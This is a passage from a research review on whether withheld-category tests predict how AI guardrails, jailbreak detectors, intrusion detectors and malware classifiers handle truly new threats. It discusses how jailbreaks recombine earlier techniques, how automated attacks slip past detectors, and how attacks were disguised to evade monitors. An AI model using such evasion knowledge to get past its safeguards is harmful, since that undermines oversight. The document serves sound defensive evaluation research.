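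Measuring R_u properly would mean removing a harm from the pretraining data as well as the safety training, as E2E did with the overlapping actions in Kinetics. For a large language model, this would require a new pretraining run and a reliable way to find every passage about the harm. It would be more practical with a model as small as LEG.

Until somebody does this, prior exposure makes good scores on withheld categories harder to interpret than bad ones. Text about copyright is common, so DeBERTa-v3 was probably pretrained on some before Islam and Surdeanu withheld the category, yet LEG still did badly on it. For a threat that no text describes, such a guardrail would have even less relevant pretraining data. The defenders' argument also weakens with time, because a guardrail's pretraining data stop at a fixed date. The longer it is used without an update, the more of the threats it encounters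 will have appeared after that date.

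## How new threats have differed from earlier ones

A held-out category score is a fair forecast of performance on future threats only if those threats differ from today's in much the same way that known categories differ from each other. Researchers can test this on past data by training a detector on what was known by a given date and measuring how well it handles threats that appeared later. Malware has the longest dated record and gives the best measurements. Researchers who study zero-day attacks and jailbreaks have less data, but they have looked more closely at what was new about each threat.

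### Zero-day attacks

*Zero Day Attacks* (Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju, 2026) studies what was new about real zero-day attacks, in the strict sense of attacks on undiscovered flaws. The researchers gathered 42 incidents from a four-year period themselves. They added 380 records from Google Project Zero, a team that tracks flaws attackers exploited before a fix existed, and 892 from ZERO-DAY.cz, a public database that goes back to 2006. The three sets overlap and together contain 937 different records.

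Jibunoh and colleagues labeled the source of novelty only for the 42 incidents, by working out how each attack had happened and which part of it was new. They sorted the two larger sets only by type of flaw, using ChatGPT for a first pass and then checking every label by hand.

They concluded that the flaw was new but that attackers mostly used it for familiar purposes. Log4Shell, for example, was a flaw in a widely used logging library that let an attacker make a server fetch and run outside code. Attackers had long tried to run code on other people's servers, but it was surprising that a logging tool made this possible. Even the flaws were usually of familiar types. Memory corruption, a class of programming error, accounted for 268 of Project Zero's 380 records and was the most common cause in every year from 2015 to 2025.

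Jibunoh and colleagues count an attack as a zero-day only if it exploited an unknown flaw, and they exclude new techniques used against known flaws. By that definition, every incident had to involve a new flaw. Only the finding that the behaviour was familiar could have turned out otherwise, and it is based on 42 incidents.

If zero-day attacks usually behave like earlier attacks, a detector that monitors behaviour could catch one without having encountered the flaw it exploits. Jibunoh and colleagues are more pessimistic, because they think many of these attacks look statistically normal. A classifier trained on attacks should recognise those that follow a known attack pattern, but will probably miss those that look like ordinary traffic. Jibunoh and colleagues also point out that no machine-learning detector reported Log4Shell in the eight years before its disclosure. That is weak evidence,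 since a traffic detector has nothing to find until somebody uses the flaw.

Leave-one-attack-out tests withhold a class such as port scans or denial-of-service attacks, so the detector faces unfamiliar behaviour, whether or not the underlying flaw is new. Most of the zero-day attacks in the review instead combined a new flaw with familiar behaviour. The score on a withheld class could therefore be far too low as a forecast for attacks like those.

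In one experiment, Zaro trained three of the detectors on the earliest 70% of each attack family's traffic and tested them on the latest 30%. They caught between 96.2% and 99.8% of later attacks from families in the training data, but between 18.2% and 69.6% of attacks from withheld families. If a new flaw leaves the attacker's behaviour unchanged, the higher range is the better guide, although it is certainly too high because the whole dataset covers only five days of traffic. A forecast of the detection rate could be 20% or 97% depending on what "new" means, so it isn't much use until somebody defines the term.

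A test closer to zero-day attacks would group the training examples by the flaw they exploit, then withhold some flaws while keeping the attack techniques in the training data. This kind of test may become more relevant, since AI has made flaws much easier to find. Jibunoh and colleagues cite Anthropic's Mythos model, which has found thousands of previously unknown flaws in operating systems, browsers and other common software, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. If attackers have similar tools, the number of new flaws they exploit could rise quickly without any change in what they do afterwards.

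### Jailbreaks made from older parts

In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) similarly hypothesize that new jailbreaks are largely recombinations of techniques from earlier ones. They used an automated pipeline to extract individual techniques, which they call adversarial skills, from 32 attack papers published over two years. They then compressed these skills into a sparse dictionary, a list of basic elements chosen so that any one skill can be described using only a few of them. A language model wrote a readable description of each element.

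Attacks not used to build the dictionary could be described well as combinations of a few earlier skills. The descriptions improved steadily as the dictionary covered more skills. Some of that improvement may be automatic, because adding skills to a dictionary can't make the best available description worse.

Whether an attack counts as new also depends on how finely its techniques are described. If the dictionary has an entry for "disguise the request in a code", a code invented for one conversation is an old element, even though it may be entirely new to a detector that has never seen it. Almost any attack is a recombination of old elements if the descriptions are coarse enough, so the hypothesis is only useful if the elements are specific enough for a model to learn from.

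Dabas and colleagues tested this by training language models on varied combinations of skills. The models became substantially more resistant to unseen attacks, including ones spread over several messages, and still rarely refused harmless requests. Covering more skills was important, and adding more data alone was not enough. This is better evidence than the dictionary alone, because it means a model can use the shared elements. But the result concerns a chat model's own refusals, and a separate guardrail might not benefit as much. The 32 papers also come from researchers who read each other's work, which would make recombination more common among them than among attackers who don't publish.

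If the hypothesis is right, it supports withholding techniques to rehearse for new attacks, but with a change to the usual design. Suppose the training data contain attacks that use role-play, attacks that use a code, and attacks that use both. Removing every attack that uses role-play tests performance on a new element, which would be rare. To test performance on a new combination, which would be common, a developer would remove only the attacks that use both. A poor score on the first test might make the developer too worried about the typical new jailbreak.

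Even so, "largely" allows for a few attacks with elements that nobody has used before. An adversary who finds one can keep using it for as long as it works, so such attacks might account for a larger share of the damage than of published techniques.

### Ten months of jailbreak attempts

In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date. Their dataset has about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, all dated between February and December 2023. The harmless prompts are real messages to a chatbot. About 900 of the jailbreaks are not simulated, and most of those came from forums such as Reddit and Discord.

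The other 3,000 jailbreaks simulate what users might have sent. Piet and colleagues took 76 jailbreak texts from archived pages of a website where people voted on which ones worked. For each day, they drew ten texts and attached a harmful request to each. On average, half of the draws favoured the texts with the most votes, to imitate novices, and half favoured those gaining votes fastest, to imitate people who follow the latest methods.

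With a false positive rate of 0.1%, a detector trained only on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Each week, a second version labelled the new prompts, added them to its training data with those labels, and retrained, with no human help after the first month. Over the whole test period, it missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 4.2% for the fixed detector. Retraining on correct human labels did no better.

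Self-training can only work this well if each week's attacks are similar to the previous week's. Piet and colleagues also tested the self-training detector on much less similar attacks, generated by two automated methods that search for text that gets around a model's safeguards. Neither method appears in the dataset. The detector caught 9% of the 1,600 prompts from one method and 12% of the 1,200 from the other.

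| Jailbreaks | Caught |
|---|---|
| Next nine months, fixed detector | 95.8% |
| Next nine months, weekly self-training | 99.7% |
| First automated method | 9% |
| Second automated method | 12% |

The two automated methods are in effect held-out categories. A developer who had used them to forecast performance on future jailbreaks would have expected the detector to catch about one in ten, but it caught nearly all of the human-written attacks that came next. The low score would have been a good forecast if attackers had switched to automated methods. The dataset can't show which outcome was more likely, because Piet and colleagues deliberately excluded automated attacks, reasoning that they were less common and took more expertise.

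Several other choices make the drift look slow. The 76 texts supply 3,000 prompts, so each text appears about 39 times on average, with a different request attached. A text enters the dataset on the day its vote total peaked, and its earlier use doesn't count, so "new" here means newly popular. All the attacks fit into a single message and work for any harmful request. Most importantly, Piet and colleagues assume that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't try to get round it. Someone who tested prompts against the detector until one got through could find new attacks much faster than new ones became popular on a website.

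Self-training can also fail when a new type of attack arrives, because a detector that catches a tenth of the new prompts will label the rest harmless and train on them. It may cause problems even when attacks change slowly. A detector that was first trained on one week of data instead of a month, and then retrained itself monthly, caught 96.7% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate. A detector that never retrained caught 98.0%.

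For this reason, Piet and colleagues built a second system that tests what a prompt does. If a prompt gets a harmful answer, the system replaces the request in it with ten other harmful requests and sends the resulting prompts to a small language model. It flags the original prompt if the answers cover at least five kinds of harm. At a 1% false positive rate on the main dataset, the system caught 81.5% of the jailbreaks there, far fewer than the self-training detector did. But it caught 40% and 59% of the prompts from the two automated methods. Withholding a technique hurts a detector less if the detector relies on something every successful jailbreak has in common.

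### Malware families that appeared later

A malware family is a group of malicious programs that share code or authorship. Security companies constantly name new families, so malware is the best field for comparing withheld categories with really new ones. In *BODMAS* (2021), Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues released 57,293 malicious Windows programs from 581 families, with the date when each first appeared, and 77,142 harmless programs. They trained a detector on roughly the first month of malware, set it to flag about 0.1% of harmless programs, and tested it on each of the next 12 months. For each month, they reported separate miss rates for families in the training data and families not in it.

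Let w be the share of a month's malware that belongs to new families. The overall miss rate M is then

M = w × M_new + (1 − w) × M_known

where M_new and M_known are the miss rates on new and known families. A held-out category split tries to forecast M_new. Since Yang and colleagues give M, M_new and M_known, the formula can be solved for w, which also gives the share of all misses that came from new families. Each row below averages three monthly figures.

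| Months | Missed, known families | Missed, new families | New families' share of malware | New families' share of misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2019 | 2.5% | 31.7% | 3% | 28% |
| January–March 2020 | 2.7% | 24.3% | 3% | 24% |
| April–June 2020 | 2.5% | 7.9% | 8% | 21% |
| July–September 2020 | 5.2% | 12.9% | 14% | 26% |

The detector missed a larger share of malware from new families than from known ones in every month. Averaged over the year, it missed 19% of malware from new families and 3% from known ones. In October 2019 it missed 68 of 158 programs from new families, or 43%, and 3% of the rest. The defenders of held-out categories are therefore right that a random split doesn't show how much worse a detector can do on new families.

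New families caused only about a quarter of the misses (last column), because most malware still came from families the detector already knew. Even a perfect forecast of M_new would not have explained the other three quarters.

The miss rate on new families also varied, from 43% in October to 6% in June. A few large families that happened to be easy to detect could cause a swing that large. A forecast of 20% would have been about right for the year as a whole but wrong for most months.

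A detector that catches 81% of new malware does much better than those Zaro tested on withheld network attacks, which caught between 23% and 76% on average. The data and models differ, but so does the breadth of the categories. Zaro tested six broad families, such as port scans and botnets, while the malware data have 581 families, many of which probably resemble each other closely. A new malware family is more like a new variety of investment scam than like the whole of fraud. Narrower categories make a held-out test simulate a smaller change, and the test is realistic only if new threats are about as broad as the withheld categories.

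Alanazi and Alsiyat (2026), in *MalBERT-Temporal*, used the same collection with a more recent type of model. They trained it on programs from before 2020 and tested it on programs from January to September 2020, then repeated the experiment with a random split of the same size and everything else unchanged. The model missed 2.1% of malware under the random split and 4.1% under the time-ordered one. Although F1 fell by only about a point, from 98.86 to 97.84, misses nearly doubled, which matters if each one is an infected computer.

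The 2020 test set included 1,572 programs from families missing from the training data. The model caught most of these, so more than half of its 1,696 misses must have come from known families. This agrees with the breakdown from Yang and colleagues. The choice of model made far more difference than the choice of split. A random forest with the same training data and false-alarm target caught only 50.7% of the 2020 malware.

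### Known families in new forms

A forecast also has to account for how known families change, since they cause most of the misses. *TIF* (2025) describes three simultaneous changes in a set of Android malware. Some families that were common in the training period, such as Dowgin, nearly disappear later. New families, such as Artemis, appear. Airpush is present throughout, but its features shift as Android itself changes. A held-out category split imitates only the arrival of new families.

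A known family can also come back in a different form. Yang and colleagues trained a separate model to name the family of each program. One family, sfone, had 52 programs in the training month and 2,491 in May and June of the following year. Accuracy on known families dropped at the same time, and Yang and colleagues think new variants of sfone may have caused the drop.

Earlier work on Android found larger declines. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, argued that published F1 scores of up to 0.99 were too high, partly because researchers had split their data without regard to time. A detector could then train on malware that appeared after the test period, which would be impossible in real use. Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, trained a detector on one year of data and saw its F1 fall from 0.99 to 0.76 within six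 months. Retraining helps, but the extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) found that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time.

Accuracy falls most on newer malware when a model has to name the family rather than just detect malware. For *AndroTruth*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used experts' published reports to label 8,172 Android programs by family. Two classifiers named the right family more than 96% of the time on a random split. When they were trained on programs from before 2020 and tested on later programs from families in the training data, their accuracy was 10% and 8%. With a 2022 cutoff, it was 26% and 33%.

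Bai and colleagues also tested classifiers on later programs from families that were missing from the training data. No classifier can name a family it was not trained on, so they measured how well each classifier's groupings matched the true families, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. With the data split at 2020, one classifier scored 62 on new families and 47 on later members of known ones. With the split at 2022, it scored 61 on new families and 65 on known ones. The comparison is rough because the two test groups contain different numbers of families, but the known families had become about as hard to sort over time, so unfamiliar families do not appear to have been the main problem.

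Some of the difference in accuracy between random and time-ordered splits comes from near-copies in the data rather than from real change in the threats. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) turned malware files into images and trained a network to name their families. Accuracy was 45.4% on random splits and 20.6% on a time-ordered split. About 18% of the test images in the random splits had a near-copy in the training set, compared with 2.3% in the time-ordered split. The 25-point gap therefore reflects both the smaller share of near-copies and whatever was new about later malware. The same caution applies to *Better Call Graphs* (2025), where average accuracy at naming types of Android malware fell from 74.9% to 56.4% under a time-ordered split.

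Near-copies can affect a held-out category split too. Withholding the fraud category from training also removes near-copies of the fraud prompts in the test set. If a guardrail's recall on fraud then falls by 20 points, some of the drop may have occurred only because the original score depended on duplicates. Removing near-copies before making any split would separate this effect from the effect of withholding the category.

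### How the collection of samples changes the answer

A time-ordered split reflects decisions about which samples to include as well as what happened. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) compared two well-known Android datasets, APIGraph and Transcendent, over the same period, 2014 to 2018. Both datasets follow the earlier recommendations about time, but five detectors all did consistently better on APIGraph.

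They then trained on 2014 data and measured what share of later malware belonged to families present that year. New families steadily replaced the old ones in Transcendent, but there was no clear trend in APIGraph. Both datasets sample the same kind of threat on the same kind of phone in the same years, so a researcher's conclusion about whether novelty arrives steadily would depend on which dataset they used.

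The datasets cover different app markets, date programs differently, and require different numbers of antivirus products to flag a program before it counts as malware. Transcendent required four and APIGraph required 15. Chow and colleagues suggest that the higher number selects malware that is easier to detect. With either threshold, malware that no product has flagged is missing from the dataset or counts as harmless. A time-ordered test can therefore include threats that were unknown on the training date only if people recognised them before the researchers built the dataset.

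Dates also make novelty hard to measure. Many researchers date an Android program by the last change to its code, but old malware can circulate for years, as industry contacts confirmed to Chow and colleagues. When the team rebuilt the Transcendent dataset from programs available in 2025, later malware overlapped more with the 2014 families than when they rebuilt it from programs available in 2019. The apparent novelty of malware from 2017 and 2018 had changed as more samples from those years came to light.

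The date when experts describe a threat isn't a reliable substitute for the date it began to circulate. In the collection that Bai and colleagues assembled, 28% of the programs appeared in a public report more than a year after somebody first submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. A test that dated those programs by the report would treat them as new, even though a detector could already have trained on them, possibly with the label "harmless".

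The result can also depend on the date researchers choose to separate past from future, which Chow and colleagues call temporal luck. A detector may look good because the months after that date happened to be easy. For example, the detector from Yang and colleagues would look much better if judged on June 2020 than on October 2019. Testing on one dated split therefore gives only a single sample, as does testing on one withheld category.

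### Testing the forecast itself

With enough dated families, researchers could test exchangeability directly. For a date t, let A(t) be the leave-one-family-out average among the families known by then. Let N(t) be the average recall on families that first appeared later, for a detector trained on everything known at t. Each family counts once in both averages, and both use the same false positive rate. The error in the forecast is

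D(t) = A(t) − N(t)

If known and new families are exchangeable, D(t) should average close to zero over many dates, though it would tend to be slightly negative because each detector behind A(t) trains on one family fewer. A positive average would mean that withheld families are easier to detect than new ones, as the critics expect. If the average were much more negative than the one missing family could explain, held-out tests would be too pessimistic.

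Yang and colleagues measured something close to N(t), but they counted programs instead of families and did not measure A(t), which would have required withholding families from the training month. Zaro withheld families but did not measure N(t), since all its families were already known and all its traffic came from the same week. In its tests, withholding families on top of the time-ordered split lowered average recall by another 3 to 8 points, depending on the detector.

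The data for a proper test already exist. *FARM* (2026) uses BenchMFC, a collection of more than 223,000 malicious programs from 526 families that appeared between 2012 and 2022. It takes eight families for training, eight that evolved over time and eight that are new to the model, with 500 programs in each family. This separates change within known families from the arrival of new ones. *LAMDA* (2025) offers over a million Android programs from a 12-year span, about 37% of them malicious, covering 1,380 families. That is enough to calculate D(t) at many dates, so the result would depend less on which date was chosen. It also has far more categories than any guardrail taxonomy.

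A result for malware might not apply to AI guardrails. Malware authors often reuse code, so a new malware family probably resembles earlier families more than a new kind of AI harm resembles earlier harms. A guardrail developer would need a record of harmful prompts showing when each prompt first appeared and when someone first named its category. The jailbreak data from Piet and colleagues include dates for ways of getting around safeguards, but not for the harmful subjects.

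## Who chooses the withheld categories, and how the choice changes the score

A developer can only withhold a category that already has a name and labelled examples. Somebody first has to notice the harm and name it, annotators have to collect enough examples, and a researcher has to choose it for the test. If the harms that get through these steps are easier to detect than the ones that don't, the score will be too high. This can happen even when the model has had no prior exposure to the withheld category.

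### Four filters

The first filter probably raises the score, since people tend to notice severe harms first and guardrails seem to handle those better. In *Poly-Guard*, attacks meant to get content past guardrails succeeded less often in the more severe categories. One guardrail, WildGuard, stopped nearly all attacks in categories classed as prohibited, but noticeably fewer in those classed as suggestive. Severity alone may not explain the difference, because developers may also have trained these guardrails on more examples of the severe harms.

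The second filter, naming, seems to change the score in the same direction. With full training, Islam and Surdeanu's LEG had an F1 of 79.8 on the leftover "other harms" group in WildGuardMix, which means it caught about 66% of the prompts. Its average F1 on the named categories was 93.1, and only one of them, social stereotypes and unfair discrimination, scored lower than "other harms". One mixed group is weak evidence, and annotators may have put some prompts there because they weren't sure what was wrong with them. But future unknown risks may look more like that group than like a named category such as fraud.

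The third filter is the number of labelled examples. Hascoet, Ariki and Takiguchi (2019), in *On zero-shot recognition of generic objects*, studied the more than 20,000 classes of the full ImageNet collection and found that zero-shot methods did worse on classes with few images. Many of these classes were vague, such as "covering" and "ringer". The researchers think fewer images made it into the collection because annotators couldn't agree on what belonged in these classes.

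For their own benchmark, Hascoet and colleagues dropped classes with fewer than 300 images, classes with rare or ambiguous names, and photographs that an ordinary trained classifier kept getting wrong. They estimate that this cleaning, together with a fix for correct answers marked as errors, cut the error rate of a simple method from 86% to 61%. Their reasoning was sound, because a photograph that no classifier can recognise is no use for measuring zero-shot ability. But a guardrail will have to handle vague cases even if the test set leaves them out.

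The direction of this third bias is less clear for network attacks. Worms are among the rarest attacks in UNSW-NB15, yet the detectors that Sarhan and colleagues tested caught at least 98% of them. Withholding a large category also removes more training data than withholding a small one, which could lower the score on that category.

The researcher makes the final choice of which categories to withhold, and that choice can raise or lower the score. A developer with a product to sell has a reason to withhold easy categories, while a critic has a reason to withhold hard ones.

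### One model, four possible averages

LEG's F1 scores on its four withheld categories ranged from 62.2 for copyright to 100 for violence. The table gives the averages that Islam and Surdeanu would have reported if they had tested the same model on only three of the four.

| Category left out of the report | Mean F1 of the other three | Mean recall of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 95.9 | 93% |
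| Fraud and illegal activities | 87.0 | 81% |
| False or misleading information | 83.7 | 75% |
| Violence and physical harm | 83.3 | 74% |

The average share of harmful prompts that get through is 7% in the first row and 26% in the last.

Islam and Surdeanu drew their categories at random and published all four scores, so nothing suggests that they favoured easy ones. The four they drew were still slightly easier than the rest. With full training, they had an average F1 of 93.7, compared with 91.5 for the other ten, and they didn't include the two categories on which LEG did worst (stereotypes and "other harms"). Of the 1,001 possible draws of four categories from 14, 71% leave out copyright and so would have missed the one serious failure that this experiment found.

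### Random draws, full rotations and expert choice

Withholding a small random set of the known categories gives an unbiased but noisy sample of them, and withholding every category in turn removes the noise from random selection. Neither method corrects for the first three filters.

Experts can instead choose categories that they judge to be truly different from the rest. Redino, Nandakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Zero Day Threat Detection Using Graph and Flow Based Security Telemetry*, did this at the consulting firm Deloitte. One part of their system learns to reconstruct records of known attacks, and it flags an attack as a new type if it reconstructs the record poorly. They withheld attacks that differed from the training attacks in both tactics and technique, so that a new strain of a familiar botnet would not count as a new threat. They also tested such strains separately, to check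 that the system treated them as familiar.

They withheld nine attack types in turn. Recall, here the share of withheld attacks that the system flagged as new, averaged 65% and ranged from 29% to 92%. Much of the variation depended on where the data came from. Recall averaged 89% for the four types found in recordings of a student cyber-defence competition and 46% for the five found only in Deloitte's malware lab. A team with access to just one of these collections would have published a very different estimate of how well the system detects new attacks.

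Some of the spread may come from the alarm threshold, which Redino and colleagues set separately for each withheld type. Programs that steal data had the lowest recall, 29%, but their AUC of 0.94 was above the average of 0.91, so which category was hardest depends on the measure.

Withholding categories very different from the training data makes a test harder for a guardrail. The Deloitte system, however, flags unfamiliar inputs, so attacks unlike anything in its training data should be easier for it to detect. Redino and colleagues also used the AUC on a withheld attack type to choose which measurements to give the model, which probably raised their scores a little more.

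### Choosing by measured distance

A measure of distance can replace some of this judgement. ImageNet arranges its classes in a hierarchy, where a hawk is a kind of raptor and a raptor is a kind of bird. Researchers usually train on 1,000 classes and group the others by how many steps separate them from the nearest training class. Kampffmeyer, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Propagation for Zero-Shot Learning*, tested DGP, a method that uses the hierarchy to pass information from known classes to unknown ones. It named the right class for 26.6% of images from the nearest classes. Accuracy fell to 6.3% when the test also included classes one step further away, and to 3.0% when it included all the remaining classes. *Isometric Propagation Network for Generalized Zero-shot Learning* (2021) reported nearly the same gap, with 27.1% and 6.8% on the first two tests.

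The results cannot show how much of the drop in accuracy is due to distance, because the number of possible answers also grew, from about 1,600 to 7,800 and then 21,000. DGP's accuracy was roughly 420, 490 and 630 times what random guessing would achieve on the three tests. By this crude measure, the method did no worse on the more distant classes.

Hascoet and colleagues found that every class in the nearest group is the parent or child of a training class, so a system can do well just by treating each new class as its closest neighbour in the training set. They built a trivial method that does this, and a new test of 500 classes chosen to be far from the training classes relative to their distance from each other. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

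| Method | Nearest classes | One step further | All classes | New test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGP | 26.6 | 6.3 | 3.0 | 14.1 |
| Trivial method | 20.3 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| ConSE | 7.6 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 10.7 |
| ESZSL | 6.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 13.5 |
| DeViSE | 5.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 11.2 |

On the nearest classes, the trivial method easily beat the three older methods in the bottom rows. On the new test, the trivial method was nearly useless, and DGP's lead over ESZSL shrank from 20 points to less than one. The older methods improved, probably because the new test has fewer classes and cleaner images. Most of DGP's lead depended on which classes the researchers withheld.

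To choose the new classes, Hascoet and colleagues divided each class's distance from its nearest training class by its distance from the nearest other test class. The distance between test classes matters less for a guardrail that only answers "safe" or "unsafe". A more useful ratio for a guardrail might divide a category's distance from the nearest known harm by its distance from the nearest safe prompts. Copyright would probably have a high ratio, because harmless prompts can closely resemble copyright violations.

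### Whole families and single species

Bird photographs allow a better comparison, because researchers have split them in two ways while keeping the number of classes the same. In *Link the head to the "beak"*, Elhoseiny, Zhu and colleagues (2017) sorted the 404 classes of the NABirds dataset into 50 groups, such as hawks. For the easy version, they withheld a fifth of the classes in each group, so a withheld hawk class always had other hawks in the training data. For the hard version, they withheld a fifth of the groups whole. Both versions have 323 training classes and 81 test classes.

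They used a similar pair of splits for CUB, a smaller bird dataset. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its later results come from a comparison in *PEEB* (Pham, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

| Dataset and method | Easy: relatives in training | Hard: whole group withheld |
|---|---|---|
| NABirds, Elhoseiny and colleagues (2017) | 30.3 | 8.1 |
| NABirds, DPZSL (2023) | 40.8 | 8.2 |
| NABirds, PEEB (2024) | 28.3 | 24.3 |
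| CUB, Elhoseiny and colleagues (2017) | 37.2 | 9.7 |
| CUB, DPZSL (2023) | 45.4 | 15.5 |
| CUB, PEEB (2024) | 44.7 | 20.3 |

The 2017 method lost almost three quarters of its accuracy when its training data contained no relatives of the test birds. The loss might be smaller for a guardrail. *Write a Classifier* (2016) explains that withholding all the albatrosses also forces the system to tell them apart at test time, using only written descriptions. The hard version therefore removes helpful relatives from training and adds confusing ones to the list of answers, but a guardrail that doesn't have to name the harm faces only the first difficulty.

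The choice of split also swapped the best and worst of the seven methods that Pham, Chen and colleagues compared on NABirds. DPZSL was best on the easy version and worst on the hard one, and PEEB was the reverse. PEEB's lead on the hard version needs some caution because its pretraining left out every species in the two test datasets but included photographs of almost all the world's other birds, so it had almost certainly seen other members of the "withheld" groups.

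### The grain of a taxonomy

Both bird tests fit the description "81 classes withheld from training", and a similar description of a guardrail test can hide the same difference. A developer could withhold romance scams while training on investment scams and invoice fraud, or could withhold all fraud. Either would count as a test on an unseen category, but Zaro's results on distributed denial-of-service attacks suggest that the first test is much weaker.

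Whoever writes the taxonomy influences the score before anyone chooses a split. ProGuard's taxonomy, for example, divides 11 broad categories into 28 narrow ones, so at least 18 of the narrow categories share a broad category with another. If a developer withheld the narrow categories one at a time, most of the tests would leave a closely related category in the training data, and the average score would mainly measure performance on new variants of known harms.

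Convention can have the same effect. According to *Creativity Inspired Zero-Shot Learning* (2019), the easy bird split is more common in the literature because researchers consider it more natural. That may well be true for birds, since a newly described species usually belongs to a known group. Whether it is true for AI harms depends on how closely future harms resemble known ones.

A taxonomy is also only a rough guide to how similar two categories are. *Zero-Shot Learning Based on Knowledge Sharing* (2021) compared the meanings of bird class names and found a similarity of 84% between two gulls and 17% between a gull and a jay. But some pairs from different groups were at least as similar as some pairs from the same group. Likewise, two harms can be far apart in a policy document even when the prompts about them are nearly identical. Elhoseiny and colleagues treated their easy and hard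 splits as complementary and reported both, which would also suit guardrail evaluations.

### What a developer should report

These effects suggest some rules for anyone who publishes a held-out category score.

1. Choose the withheld categories, or the rule for drawing them, before training any model, and do not use their scores to set thresholds or select features.
2. Publish the score for every withheld category, and put the worst score and the range next to the mean.
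3. Name the training category closest to each withheld one, and give the distance between them along with the method used to measure it.
4. Report results for single categories and for whole families, if the taxonomy has more than one level.
5. List the categories left out for lack of examples, and give the fully trained model's score on any "other" group.
6. Include a trivial baseline, such as a filter that flags a prompt when its nearest neighbour in the training data is unsafe. If the baseline does almost as well as the guardrail, the withheld category was probably close to something in the training data.

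The false positive rate belongs in the report as well.

### Whether a hard split is also biased

Always withholding the most distant family is also a choice, and the resulting score is arguably no more a forecast than one from an easy split. Hascoet and colleagues chose their 500 classes to prevent one particular shortcut, and nothing suggests that the next object a system encounters will be that far from its training classes. If most new threats are variants of old ones, a score from the hardest split will be too low.

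Choosing withheld families by distance is still better than choosing them by result. A developer who decides in advance to withhold distant families, and then draws them at random, gets an unbiased estimate of performance on distant families of the known kind. Presenting that estimate as the expected performance on all new threats would be a mistake. The developer also keeps some discretion, because which families count as distant can depend on the measure of distance they choose.

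The objection loses most of its force if the developer reports scores at several distances and readers weight them by how distant they expect new threats to be. Suppose a guardrail catches 90% of prompts from withheld categories that have close relatives in training, and 50% of prompts from those that don't. If one new threat in five has no close relative, expected recall is

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%

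and if half of them have none, it is 70%. Old versions of guardrail taxonomies could help to set the weights. For each category that a developer added later, a researcher could measure how close it was to the nearest category already on the list. Harms that nobody has added yet would still be missing from that record.

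## Open-world tests in which someone else supplies the new threats

A developer who withholds a category could still have looked at its examples while building the detector. An outside evaluator can instead collect or invent new threats and hide them until the detector is finished. The developer then has no influence over what counts as new, but the test still depends on the evaluator's choices.

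### The DARPA evaluations of 1998 and 1999

In 1998, DARPA sponsored a blind test of intrusion detectors at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. The laboratory built an isolated network that imitated the traffic between a small Air Force base and the internet. Six research groups tuned their systems on seven weeks of this traffic, with the attacks labelled. They then received two weeks of unlabelled traffic and had to list the attacks they found.

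Lippmann, Fried and colleagues report in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems* that the test traffic contained 120 attacks, including 15 types missing from the training data. Eleven of these types were recent attacks, and the laboratory invented the other four by looking for weaknesses that nobody had exploited yet. One of those four, HTTP-tunnel, made a victim's computer visit the attacker's web page once a day. The page looked ordinary, but the attacker hid commands in its replies.

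At 10 false alarms a day, the two best systems in each category caught an average of 63% to 93% of old attacks, depending on the category. Their performance on new types of attack varied much more.

| Attack category | Detection of new types | How the new types compared with the old |
|---|---|---|
| Probes, which scan a network for weaknesses | No significant difference from old types | Same protocols and services |
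| User to root, where an ordinary user gains full control of a machine | No significant difference from old types | Different flaws, but similar steps afterwards |
| Denial of service | Below 25% | Substantially different attacks |
| Remote to local, where an outsider gains access to a machine | Below 25% | Different services and mechanisms |

The training data covered all four broad categories, so a developer could not have predicted from a new attack's category whether the detector would catch it. Detection depended on how closely the attack resembled earlier ones in the traffic that the detector examined. Most systems missed even a new version of one old attack that differed mainly in the size of the files it downloaded.

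The three best systems all completely missed the same nine of the 15 new types: the laboratory's four inventions and five of the 11 recent attacks. If the invented attacks were no harder to detect than the recent ones, the chance of all four being among the nine would be about 9%. This is weak evidence for the critics' view that threats nobody has noticed are harder to detect than known ones that a developer has withheld.

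The laboratory designed its second evaluation mainly to measure how well detectors handled new attacks. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) reports tests of 18 systems from eight groups on more than 200 attacks of 58 types. The best system in each category caught an average of 72% of old attacks and 19% of new ones. Every system missed ten of the types completely. These results came despite a lenient rule that did not penalise a system for missing attacks its developers had said it wasn't built to detect.

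The evaluators also disguised some of the 1998 attacks to get past the kind of network monitor they had tested that year, for example by encoding attack scripts so that telltale keywords never appeared in the traffic. Network monitors did much worse on the disguised attacks, while systems that read the victim machine's audit records still caught many of them. Withholding a category does not test this kind of adaptation.

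Lippmann and colleagues also proposed a way to predict some failures without running a test. An attack will get through if it leaves no trace in the data the detector reads, or if the detector doesn't extract the feature that would reveal it. Many systems missed an attack on ARP, the protocol that matches network addresses to machines, because they did not monitor that protocol or did not check for duplicate replies. This analysis can show that a detector will miss a threat, but not that it will catch one, and it requires a description of the threat.

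### Clues left by the simulation

Test data from an outside evaluator can still contain accidental clues. Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, demonstrated this with a detector that they say "could not possibly work". It checks one byte of the first packet in each incoming connection and raises an alarm if that byte's value did not appear in training. The best version, which used the third byte of the sender's address, caught 79 of 177 attacks with 43 false alarms. That would have been competitive with the top systems in the 1999 evaluation.

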